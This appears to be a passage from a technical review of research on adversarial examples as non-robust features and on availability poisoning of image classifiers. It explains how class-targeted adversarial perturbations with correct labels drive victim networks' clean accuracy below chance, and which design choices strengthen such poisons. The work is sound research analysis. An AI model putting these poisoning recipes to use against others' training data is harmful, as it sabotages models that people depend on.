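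A score above 0.10 doesn't show that an attack relies entirely on features, and the researchers expect a continuous spectrum between the two kinds. The four copies also share the attacked network's architecture and training routine, so a weakness common to all ResNet-50s would be counted as a feature of the data. The researchers attacked only towards a chosen class, so they didn't measure what untargeted perturbations consist of. Still, this is the most direct evidence available that class-targeted perturbations at poisoning strength usually consist of features.

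### How much of the signal is robust?

Goh instead asked whether any features carried by the perturbations in the relabelling experiment are non-robust. He took ten linear features, one for each CIFAR-10 class, from a linear classifier trained to be robust. Because the features are linear, he could prove how much they change under attack instead of estimating it. He then trained a classifier on the relabelled images using only these features, which gave leakage figures of 23.5 per cent for random targets and 6.81 per cent for fixed ones.

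Goh compared the 23.5 per cent accuracy from ten simple robust features with a total of 88 per cent, which is the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet. The correct comparison is with the CIFAR-10 figure, 63.3 per cent. After subtracting the 10 per cent that guessing gives from both figures, the ten features recover about a quarter of the random-target network's accuracy. Goh called his figure a weak lower bound because features from a deep robust network might recover more.

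The fixed-target result was stronger. The score of 6.81 per cent is below chance, so the robust features pointed to the wrong classes, as the theory predicts. Goh had certified these features only for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25, half the attack's budget, so the attack might have reversed them, but the low score is evidence that it did not. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on this dataset.

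*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations contain features people can identify, and offers these as a partial explanation of why relabelled training works. This corrects the common description of non-robust features as meaningless to people more than it contradicts the account itself. A faint outline of a cat that people could recognise once it was isolated and amplified could still be non-robust if a small perturbation could reverse it.

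### Does relabelling only copy the crafting model?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, changed only the labels and left the images alone. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, so that it reached 63.1 per cent on the test set, and had it classify all 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images that it got wrong, with the network's wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7 per cent on the ordinary test set.

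In a stranger version, Wallace trained a small network on handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures classified 91 per cent of real handwritten digits correctly, although it had never seen a digit. Wallace concluded that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment are unnecessary. He regarded relabelling as a form of distillation, because labels produced by a trained network carry information about what it learned, and a new network can recover some of that information.

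Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about the leak but disagreed about what it implies. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on such labels will learn the same association, which holds often enough to help on the test set. In their view, the new network has learned a real feature of the data from a wrong label, and the relabelled adversarial examples work the same way.

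This reply does not cover one of Wallace's examples. He placed 32 random points on a plane, labelled them at random, and trained a small network to fit them all. He then trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first, using the first network's labels for them, and it classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Because the original labels were random, the data had no predictive features to learn, so the second network must have recovered the first one's decision boundary. Engstrom and colleagues replied that a few labelled points can determine a simple classifier, but a deep network can fit far more points than its training set contains, so its outputs on the training set need not reveal how it behaves on other inputs. They cited a failed attempt by other researchers to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random inputs.

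Nakkiran's dataset settles much of this. Nearly all of its images carry the label that the crafting model gives them. If agreement with the model were enough for distillation, a new network should have learned from these images, but it scored 2.5 per cent. What the crafting model passes on must therefore be something that other networks can also learn and use on ordinary photographs. Whether to call that a feature of the data or of the networks trained on it is partly a question of terminology.

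### Why a network could learn from perturbations

Two theoretical papers try to derive the relabelling result. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. They assumed that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two of them resemble each other much when compared pixel by pixel, and that training continues indefinitely. An earlier theorem by other researchers shows that the decision boundary of such a network is linear. The best perturbation for image $n$ with target $y_n^{\text{adv}}$ is then

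$$\eta_n = \varepsilon\, y_n^{\text{adv}}\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|},$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the training images and their true labels, and the $\lambda_k$ are positive weights. If cats are $+1$ and dogs are $-1$, the sum adds up all the cats and subtracts all the dogs. Every perturbation is a faint blend of the entire training set, which may look like noise to a person but contains what distinguishes the classes.

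Kumano and colleagues then worked out how a network that trains on the relabelled images will classify a new image $z$. Its decision is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda_n^{\text{adv}}\, y_n^{\text{adv}} \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda_n^{\text{adv}}} \;+\; \varepsilon\, \frac{f(z)}{\left\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}.$$

The left-hand part comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. It sums the training labels, weighted by how similar each image is to the test image $z$. The right-hand part comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as $f(z)$, the linear function that determines the crafting model's answer. With random targets, the contributions of the visible images largely cancel, while those of the perturbations all have the same sign. For a test image that weakly resembles many training images, the visible part has order at most $d/N$ and the perturbation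 part has order $d/\sqrt{N}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $N$ the number of training images. The perturbation part is therefore larger when there are enough training images. The wrong labels can still prevail for test images that closely resemble a few training images.

A similar result has been proved for perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs, so it can't depend on a frog picture labelled "horse" having a real horse in the background.

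The assumptions are strict and include a perturbation budget so small that the same researchers later called it unrealistically tight. The main theorem covers only random targets. To cover flipped labels, which correspond to the fixed-target dataset, the researchers also had to assume that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. They state that they do not consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust.

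*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed most of these restrictions. Its result holds for any data distribution, perturbation budget and training length, and it uses an ordinary gradient attack. But the hidden layer must be so wide that its parameters hardly change during training. The required width grows with the square of the number of pixel values, and for CIFAR-10 that square is more than nine million, though about 100 units were enough in experiments on artificial Gaussian data. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a small remainder.

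An explicit formula approximates each network. The new network provably gives the same answer as the original for any image that both formulas put in the same class and far enough from the decision boundary. Requiring the formulas to agree comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the theorem doesn't establish how many real photographs meet that requirement. The two papers show that the relabelling result can occur even with a very simple network, because its perturbations contain a summary of its training data, but they don't establish that deep networks learn from perturbations for the same reason.

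### Features that work for only one kind of training

All of these experiments use supervised learning, which trains the network on labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful without labels. They made robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the filtering procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, and trained networks on each version by three methods that ignore labels. One method trains the network to match two altered copies of the same picture, one to fill in hidden patches, and one to remove added noise. To see what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal representation and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on the original images.

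With supervised training included as a fourth method, the worst score across methods was 0.791 for robustified images and 0.307 for non-robust images. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, much like the trigger in a backdoor attack, which also predicts a label despite having no meaning of its own.

A milder reading of the low score is that the patterns might be informative but go unused by methods that train without labels. A non-robust image still looks like the unrelated picture it started from, so such a method can learn from the visible picture and has little need for the faint pattern. Another experiment by the same researchers complicates both readings. They extracted non-robust features from a network trained by contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image. These features gave 60.0 per cent accuracy when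 the new network also used contrastive learning, but only 18.7 per cent when it used labels. Methods without labels can evidently learn from faint patterns, but the patterns have to suit the method.

Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between models trained by different methods. For poisoning, this finding limits where the attack should work more than it undermines the non-robust feature account. A poisoner whose crafting model was trained with labels should expect to harm victims who also train with labels, but can't count on harming others.

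Their results more seriously weaken the other half of the original evidence, the robustified images that gave ordinary networks some resistance to attack. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than PGD, a network trained with labels on such images classified 18.9 per cent of test images correctly at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.9 per cent that Ilyas and colleagues reported. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the figure was 12.4 per cent, and for the worst of the four training methods it was 0.23 per cent. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone.

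Crawford and colleagues explained the same gap differently. At 8/255, their network trained on robustified images got 2.0 per cent right, against 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained one. If an unrelated weakness were responsible, most successful attacks should have been bugs, but fewer than 10 per cent scored below 0.10. When they used their network as a filter to make another "robust" dataset, the images looked much like the non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features had survived the filtering. On either explanation, the robustified dataset did not fully isolate robust features.

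*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that these features are also widespread in medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unperturbed test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. The two findings are compatible because a useful feature has to agree with the label only on average, so it can still mislead a network on some images.

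### Superposition as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but it can store more than $n$ features if few of them are active at once. These features interfere with each other. When feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$, feature $j$ appears to be active by $a_i \langle f_i, f_j \rangle$, where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two directions. The total interference stays small on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it add up. For example, fifty features that each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, each raised by 0.2, together produce as much "cat" as a fully active cat feature.

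Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack mostly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In real networks, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly. More robust versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet were easier to decompose into separate features, which they interpret as less superposition.

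*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives another reason to expect the problem in large classifiers. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions but must distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes. This argument does not apply to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, though features could still overlap in earlier layers.

Superposition would explain how an attack works on one network, but it has more trouble explaining why a new network trained on relabelled adversarial examples can classify ordinary images. If a perturbation towards "cat" mostly activates unrelated features that happen to interfere with "cat" in the crafting model, the new network should learn to associate those unrelated features with cats, which would not help it recognise real ones. Gorton and Lewis answer that attacks encode interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits",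 but they do not test this on relabelled data. If those combinations do help a new network classify ordinary images, then at this level of description their account agrees with that of Ilyas and colleagues and adds a mechanism.

### The version that poisoning needs

Some adversarial examples are bugs, and non-robust features are not equally useful to every kind of learner, so two broad readings of the 2019 paper have failed. A narrower claim has held up: the perturbations standard PGD makes against an ordinarily trained classifier contain patterns that a new classifier can learn from labels and then use on ordinary images. The critics' own replications support this claim, though they leave the size of the effect less certain than its existence. On fixed targets, where robust features can't help, Nakkiran obtained 23.7 and 33.2 per cent accuracy and Crawford and colleagues 33.4 per cent, all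 below the original 43.7 per cent.

Poisoning depends only on this narrower claim. Poisoners choose the attack, so they can avoid Nakkiran's method, which would produce bugs. Their victims train with labels, the setting where the patterns are known to work. A pattern may come from the photographs, from how the crafting model processes them or from overlapping directions inside a layer. Its origin makes no difference to the victim's accuracy, provided that new networks learn the pattern and respond to it in clean images. In a 2019 addendum to his comment, Nakkiran pointed out that the relabelling result directly implies a poisoning attack, which could even make a classifier swap cats and dogs.

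## How do correctly labelled images teach a network the wrong thing?

In the attack that Nakkiran pointed out, the network learns something false from correctly labelled images. Suppose the poisoner perturbs every dog picture towards "cat" and keeps the label "dog". Each picture then contains two signals: the visible dog, which the perturbation is too small to change, and a faint cat pattern, which PGD has inserted partly at the expense of the picture's own faint dog pattern. The victim model trains on 5,000 such pictures in CIFAR-10, and in nearly all of them both signals appear with the label "dog".

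The cat pattern predicts the label "dog" especially well because it hardly occurs outside the dog images. The label mapping $g$ is a permutation, so the poisoner pushes only one class, dogs, towards "cat". The poisoner also pushes the real cats towards another class, which weakens their own cat pattern. Few examples then pair the pattern with the label "cat", so the network learns to treat it as evidence for "dog".

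An ordinary photograph of a cat then gives the victim model evidence for both "cat" and "dog". The visible cat supports "cat", because the training pictures that showed cats had that label, but the faint cat pattern supports "dog". If the pattern outweighs the visible content, the model classifies the cat as a dog.

The same reasoning applies to every class. The faint pattern of class $j$ appears in the training data on pictures of the class $i$ for which $g(i) = j$, and those pictures have the label $i$. A victim model that relies on the patterns will therefore classify a clean image of class $j$ as

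$$i = g^{-1}(j).$$

Pushing dog images towards "cat" makes the model classify clean cats as dogs. Clean dogs are classified as whichever class the poisoner pushed towards "dog", which is "cat" only if the mapping swaps the two. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Fowl and colleagues pushed each class towards the one three places along the standard list, so dogs were pushed towards "ship" and birds towards "dog". By this rule, their victim models should classify clean ships as dogs and clean dogs as birds.

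This account also suggests why a modest share of clean pictures restores the model's accuracy in the mixing experiments. Clean pictures of cats labelled "cat" contradict the false association, so the network has to use the visible content to tell them from dogs that carry a cat pattern.

### The relabelled dataset with its old labels back

In the fixed-target dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, images of dogs are perturbed to make a network classify them as frogs, and are labelled "frog". Restoring the original labels turns the dataset into a correctly labelled poison.

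We can work out roughly what this poison would do without training a new network. The mapping is a permutation, so restoring the labels only renames the classes. For example, every image that was labelled "frog" is now labelled "dog". Training does not depend on class names, so apart from random variation it would produce the same network with its outputs renamed in the same way, and the poisoned network would output "dog" wherever the relabelled one output "frog".

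We can therefore directly translate the results that Ilyas and colleagues reported for clean test images. The columns on the right show each answer after the renaming.

| Answer for a clean image of class $j$, relabelled data | Same answer, original labels | Standard crafting model | Robust crafting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $j$ (correct) | $g^{-1}(j)$ (the predicted error) | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| $g(j)$ (the shifted label) | $j$ (correct) | 16.2% | 65.5% |
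| Any other class | Any other class | 40.1% | 28.7% |

A prediction that counted as a success for the relabelled network is an error for the poisoned one. With a standard crafting model, the poison would cut the poisoned network's clean accuracy to about 16 per cent, and its most common answer by far would be the one the rule predicts. With an adversarially trained crafting model, the perturbations carry few non-robust features, and the poisoned network would keep most of its accuracy.

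Experiments support both halves of this translation. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, followed the recipe for the fixed-target dataset, with 100 attack steps per image, but kept the original labels. At a budget of 8/255, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 94.62 to 15.70 per cent. This is close to 16.2 per cent partly by luck, since Ilyas and colleagues used a much smaller budget. Fowl and colleagues tested the other half by crafting poisons on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Victim models of five architectures still reached between 77.7 and 85.6 per cent on clean images, whereas poisons from an ordinary ResNet-18 left them at 11 per cent or less.

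### A near-perfect fit that fails on the same pictures

The evidence that a victim has learned a wrong association has to come from how it fails, because low clean accuracy can have another cause. Tao and colleagues also made a poison without a crafting model, by adding one random pattern to all the dogs, another to all the cats, and so on. A ResNet-18 trained on it had a clean accuracy of 10.12 per cent, almost exactly what guessing would give. The patterns have nothing to do with real dogs or cats, so the network had presumably learned to look for them, and ordinary photographs don't contain them.

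Fowl and colleagues first checked whether networks trained on their poisoned data had learned from it. Some earlier poisons were meant to stop training from making progress, for instance by making the gradients vanish. Theirs did not stop the networks from fitting the training data. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99 per cent of the poisoned training images correctly, and the other four architectures each classified at least 99.94 per cent correctly.

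They then removed the perturbations and tested the ResNet-18 on the same 50,000 pictures it had trained on. It classified only 6.16 per cent correctly, although the perturbations had changed each colour value by no more than 8 out of 255. On test photographs it had never seen, it got 6.25 per cent right.

A network that had overfitted in the ordinary way, by memorising its training pictures, should recognise them better than new ones, but this network did equally badly on both. Its accuracy depends on whether the perturbation is present. Fowl and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual roles, because the clean photographs are now adversarial examples for the victim. Subtracting the perturbation from a poisoned dog image that the victim classifies correctly is a change within the budget, and it usually makes the victim misclassify the image.

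The size of the change cannot explain the failure. When the same researchers trained a ResNet-18 on images with random noise at the same budget, it still reached 90.52 per cent accuracy on clean images. This counts against the popular explanation that adversarial examples do harm merely because they lie off the "manifold" of natural images (the small region of all possible pixel combinations that real photographs occupy), since noisy images lie off it too.

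The score of 6 per cent is also lower than the 10 per cent that guessing would give, as one would expect if the network had learned to associate real features of one class with another. *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the same work, concluded that learning from one kind of image is "useless" for classifying the other. That understates the effect, because useless training would leave the network at chance.

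These figures come from the untargeted poison, which has no fixed mapping, but the mechanism should still push the score below chance. An untargeted attack moves each image out of its true class, so the faint cat pattern may end up on dogs, deer and frogs, but seldom on a picture labelled "cat". A victim that relies on the pattern will give clean cats various labels, but rarely "cat". The same architecture scored 7.25 per cent after training on the class-targeted poison, which is also below chance.

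### Errors that follow the attack

A class-targeted poison allows a sharper test, because the rule $g^{-1}(j)$ specifies one of nine possible wrong answers for each class. Fowl and colleagues compared a heatmap of the crafting model's attack matrix with a heatmap of how a newly trained victim model classifies clean test images. They found that the victim confuses exactly the same pairs of classes as the crafting model.

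The rule predicts that the victim's errors will match the attack matrix with its rows and columns swapped. If the crafting model classifies poisoned dogs as cats, the attack matrix has a high value in the row for dogs and the column for "cat". The victim's errors should then appear in the row for cats and the column for "dog". Fowl and colleagues describe this same direction, in which a network trained on dogs that they had pushed towards "cat" classifies clean cats as dogs.

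This is the most specific evidence for the mechanism. The victim is trained without access to the crafting model or its predictions, and its training labels don't reveal the mapping. If the perturbations were arbitrary tags, we would not expect the victim to confuse ships with dogs in particular. The evidence is limited because Fowl and colleagues present the result as a pair of pictures and don't report how often the victim gives the expected wrong class. The translation of the relabelled dataset gives a rate of 43.7 per cent, but for a weaker attack.

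In an older experiment, errors followed a fixed mapping more closely than that. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a separate network to perturb handwritten digits so that a victim model would misread every 1 as a 2, every 2 as a 3, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. The victim classified only 1.48 per cent of clean test digits correctly and gave the intended wrong digit for 79.7 per cent. Because the researchers had optimised the perturbations for this outcome, the experiment shows that correctly labelled data can steer a network's errors, but not which kind of feature steers them. Fowl and colleagues optimised only against a frozen crafting model, and the pattern in the victim's errors appeared without being a target of the optimisation.

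### Changing the labels and nothing else

If the poisoned images contain real features of classes other than the ones on their labels, relabelling them should repair much of the damage. Fowl and colleagues replaced each poisoned image's original label with the crafting model's prediction for the perturbed image. They tried hard labels, which give only the model's most likely class, and soft labels, which keep its probabilities for all ten classes. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

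| Training data | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images, original labels | 10.98% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |
| Poisoned images, hard labels | 74.95% | 78.98% | 77.72% | 78.55% | 74.33% |
| Poisoned images, soft labels | 75.88% | 75.69% | 73.57% | 70.26% | 69.46% |
| House numbers (SVHN), hard labels | 31.13% | 30.19% | 40.71% | 40.31% | 34.18% |

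The top three rows use identical images. Changing only the labels raises the ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.25 to 78.98 per cent, even though a person would call the new labels wrong. The damage therefore comes from pairing the images with their true labels, not from the images alone.

Fowl and colleagues write that such models perform almost as well as models trained on clean images. This is generous, because a clean ResNet-18 reaches 94.56 per cent and the relabelled one makes about four times as many errors. Some shortfall is to be expected, since each picture's visible content now contradicts its label. The relabelled model still scores well above the 43.7 and 63.3 per cent that Ilyas and colleagues obtained from relabelled data. The larger perturbation budget probably helped, because it lets PGD insert a stronger pattern.

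Fowl and colleagues also tested whether relabelling only copies the crafting model, as shown in the last row. They used their CIFAR-10 crafting model to label pictures of house numbers from SVHN, which contain no cats, dogs or ships. They then trained new networks on these pictures and labels, and tested them on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 reached 30.19 per cent accuracy, far below its accuracy when trained on the relabelled poisons.

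They took this as confirmation that the poisoned images contain useful features, but the control is weaker than that suggests. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and all five networks did better, so they learned something about animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers. The ResNet-18's gain over chance was about three-tenths of its gain from the relabelled poisons, and the GoogLeNet's was nearly half. House numbers are also poorly suited to this kind of copying because they share so little with the test images. A new network learned more from Wallace's mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Given the SVHN result, copying could account for a fair part of the 78.98 per cent.

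Nakkiran's dataset is stronger evidence against copying, because a new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from it. The soft labels in the table add a little more evidence. If the new networks were mainly imitating the crafting model, they should have learned more from its full probabilities than from its top answer alone, but four of the five architectures learned less.

Relabelling in this way requires the model used to craft the poisons, so it is more useful for testing the mechanism than for repairing a scraped dataset.

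### Recognising cats without a picture of one

In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues separated the faint pattern from the visible content by deleting one class of picture. They started from class-targeted poisons, each labelled with the class its perturbation aimed at. That class was three places along the list from the picture's own, so the relevant part of the data looked like this:

| What the picture shows | Faint pattern | Label | In the reduced dataset? |
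|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Cat | "Cat" | Kept |
| Cat | Frog | "Frog" | Removed |
| Frog | Truck | "Truck" | Kept |

In one experiment, researchers removed every picture of a cat, clean or perturbed, from the training set. They kept the images labelled "cat", which showed aeroplanes with a perturbation that no person would notice. A network trained on this dataset could still classify clean photographs of cats as cats. Its training pictures contained no visible cat features, so it must have learned the class from the perturbations.

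The same network failed on clean frogs, which it tended to classify as trucks. The failure itself is unsurprising, because the deleted cat pictures were the only images labelled "frog", and a network doesn't learn to predict a label without examples of it. The incorrect label is more informative, because "truck" was the label on the training pictures that showed frogs.

Fowl and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network had linked features of clean frogs with "truck", although every frog in its training data was perturbed. These features are most likely the frog's visible shape and colour, which the perturbation leaves intact. On this reading, the network learns from both the visible features and the faint patterns that perturbations add. If the training data contain a faint frog pattern, the network classifies a clean frog by what it learned from that pattern, and otherwise by what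 it learned from the visible features.

When the poison keeps its original labels, the visible content and the faint pattern also compete, but the visible content supports the correct class. A victim model learns what a cat looks like from thousands of correctly labelled cats, yet it misclassifies a clean cat because the faint pattern outweighs that knowledge. A weaker perturbation should therefore reduce accuracy less. Halving the perturbation budget to 4/255 did raise the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted poison, from 7.25 to 23.79 per cent.

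### When faint features outvote a clear one

Tao and colleagues analysed a model in which the best a classifier can do with the data it has is to follow an invisible pattern when it conflicts with an obvious one.

The model has two classes, cats ($y = +1$) and dogs ($y = -1$). An image is a list of $d+1$ measurements, each of which varies independently around its average with variance $\sigma^2$. The averages are

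$$y \cdot \mu, \qquad \mu = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta).$$

The leading measurement is a robust feature, with an average of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The other $d$ measurements are non-robust, and each averages only $\eta$ for cats and $-\eta$ for dogs. If $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the two averages of a non-robust measurement differ by only a fiftieth of its standard deviation. The non-robust features here are noisy and have influence because there are many of them, whereas in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues a non-robust feature got its weight from being precise.

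For data of this kind, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average and takes the sign of the sum, $\mu^\top x$. A clean cat scores $1 + d\eta^2$ on average, and the score has a variance of $\sigma^2(1 + d\eta^2)$. The share of images that the classifier gets right is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

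The poisoner moves every faint measurement by $2\eta$ against the true class and keeps the labels. This needs a budget of only 0.02 per measurement, far too little to affect the robust feature. Poisoned cats have averages of $(1, -\eta, \dots, -\eta)$, and poisoned dogs have the opposite. The best classifier for the poisoned data keeps its positive weight on the robust feature but gives every faint measurement a weight of $-\eta$, so the faint cat pattern now counts as evidence for "dog".

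On a clean cat, the robust feature adds 1 to this classifier's score on average, and each faint feature subtracts $\eta^2$. The average score is $1 - d\eta^2$. The variance is the same as before, because it depends on the squares of the weights. Clean accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right).$$

| Number of faint features, $d$ | Clean accuracy, trained on clean data | Clean accuracy, trained on poisoned data |
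|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1,000 | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 30,000 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 80,000 | 99.9% | 1.0% |

At 10,000 faint features, $d\eta^2$ equals 1, so together they cancel the robust feature and the poisoned classifier does no better than chance. With more faint features, they outweigh the robust one, and the classifier is wrong more often than right. Features that raise clean accuracy from 84.1 to 97.7 per cent when intact lower it to 15.9 per cent when the poisoner reverses them in training.

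The model also reproduces the gap between fit and clean accuracy. The poisoned data are a mirror image of the clean data in the faint features, so the poisoned classifier does as well on poisoned images as the clean classifier does on clean ones. With 30,000 faint features, the poisoned classifier gets 97.7 per cent of poisoned images right but only 15.9 per cent of clean ones. No classifier could do better on the victim's data, so the low clean accuracy is not due to a fault in the training.

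A larger budget makes the poison more damaging in the model, as in the experiments. If the poisoner can move each faint measurement by $4\eta$, the measurement's average for cats becomes $-3\eta$, and the victim gives the false pattern three times as much weight. The same algebra gives a clean accuracy of 6.5 per cent at 30,000 features.

Tao and colleagues also considered a poisoner who strengthens the faint features instead of reversing them, so that cats look even more like cats. The classifier then relies on these features too heavily, but they still indicate the right class. Tao and colleagues prove that strengthening the features always does less harm than reversing them. With the numbers used here, it never lowers accuracy by more than about four percentage points. It also did less harm on CIFAR-10, but the loss there was much larger. Perturbations that made images look more like their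 own class lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 33 points, to 61.35 per cent, while perturbations towards a fixed wrong class lowered it to 15.70 per cent.

The mismatch is a reminder that the model is simplified. It assumes independent measurements and a classifier with the best possible weights, while a deep network learns its own features and may make little use of some once others predict the labels. The model also has only two classes, so a picture of a dog can be pushed in only one wrong direction, whereas a poisoner working with ten or a thousand classes has to choose which wrong class to push it towards.

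## Why does aiming at one fixed class do more damage than an untargeted attack?

In an untargeted attack, the gradient determines which wrong class each image is pushed towards, so one dog may be pushed towards "cat" and the next towards "deer". A class-targeted attack pushes every image of a class towards the same wrong class. In the workshop version of their paper, Fowl and colleagues used untargeted poisons for all the main results and a class-targeted one only in an appendix, to check whether a victim's errors follow the attack. The full paper compares the damage the two do, and the class-targeted poison does far more on a large dataset.

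### Ten classes and a thousand

Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each poison and measured its clean accuracy. They used CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet benchmark, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | No poison | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 66.56% | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 66.56% | 36.63% | 1.45% |
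| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.56% | 6.25% | 7.25% |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a model trained on the untargeted poison at 8/255 still classifies more than a third of the photographs correctly, while one trained on the class-targeted poison gets almost none right. The class-targeted poison also does far more damage at half the perturbation budget than the untargeted poison does at the full budget, so a small budget can't be the main reason the untargeted poison is weaker.

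The advantage on CIFAR-10 is smaller and depends on the budget. At 4/255, the class-targeted poison reduced accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points more than the untargeted poison on all five architectures. At 8/255, the untargeted poison reduced accuracy by about a point more on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, the two were level on GoogLeNet, and the class-targeted poison did more damage on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. Most of the models poisoned at 8/255 scored below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, which left little accuracy for a stronger attack to remove.

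Fowl and colleagues also tested a class-targeted poison on face recognition, where it cut accuracy on 50 protected people from 86 to 8 per cent. However, they report no results for an untargeted poison to compare it with.

ImageNet has more classes than CIFAR-10, but its pictures are also larger and there are many more of them. CIFAR-100 makes a cleaner comparison because it has as many images as CIFAR-10, of the same size, but sorts them into 100 classes. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, tested both kinds of poison on both datasets at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 9.5 per cent with the class-targeted poison and 9.6 per cent with the untargeted one. On CIFAR-100, it scored 3.2 per cent with the class-targeted poison and 42.7 per cent with the untargeted one, compared with 77.4 per cent with no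 poison. The number of classes is the most likely explanation, though CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training pictures per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

The gap can be large with ten classes too. Wang and colleagues made a second version of each CIFAR-10 poison, meant to work against more kinds of training. They applied strong random crops and colour changes to the images both when training the crafting model and when computing the perturbations. A ResNet-18 trained on these poisons in the ordinary way had the following clean accuracy.

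| Budget | Untargeted, augmented | Class-targeted, augmented |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.6% | 50.7% |
| 4/255 | 58.5% | 19.7% |
| 6/255 | 44.2% | 12.3% |
| 8/255 | 29.7% | 9.2% |

As on ImageNet, the class-targeted poison does more damage at 4/255 than the untargeted one does at 8/255. It also did more damage on four other architectures at 8/255, where accuracy was 8.9 to 12.1 per cent with the class-targeted poison and 27.8 to 43.5 per cent with the untargeted one. One possible reason is that a random crop or colour change can alter which wrong class is easiest to reach. An untargeted attack would then change direction from step to step, while a class-targeted attack would keep the same target. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

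### Untargeted poisons vary from one attempt to the next

The untargeted figures from Fowl and colleagues probably overstate how well the untargeted attack typically works. In an appendix, they say that some of their untargeted poisons worked much worse than others, and that the numbers they quote come from one of the better ones. They defend this choice by arguing that a social media company could do the same, since it holds the clean data and can test several poisons before publishing one. That's fair, but each test requires a training run, and the typical gap between the two attacks must be wider than the table shows. They don't say how many poisons they made or how widely the results varied. Wang and colleagues cite this instability as their reason for making the augmented untargeted poison only for CIFAR-10.

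Fowl and colleagues suspect that the random perturbation PGD starts from has a large effect on which wrong class an image ends up in. This is compatible with Mądry and colleagues' finding that the final loss hardly depends on the start, because two perturbations can raise the loss equally while leading to different classes.

But if every image has its own random start, the differences should average out over 50,000 images, and the share of dogs that end up as "cat" should be nearly the same in every poison. Something that affects all images at once, such as a shared starting pattern or a newly trained crafting model, could shift the whole attack matrix more easily. Comparing the attack matrices of a good poison and a bad one would help decide between these explanations. Fowl and colleagues show only one matrix, from an untargeted attack that spread its images well across the classes, and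 they guess that this spread matters for success.

### Too many targets for each class, or too few overall

Two explanations of the gap are in play, and at first sight they contradict each other.

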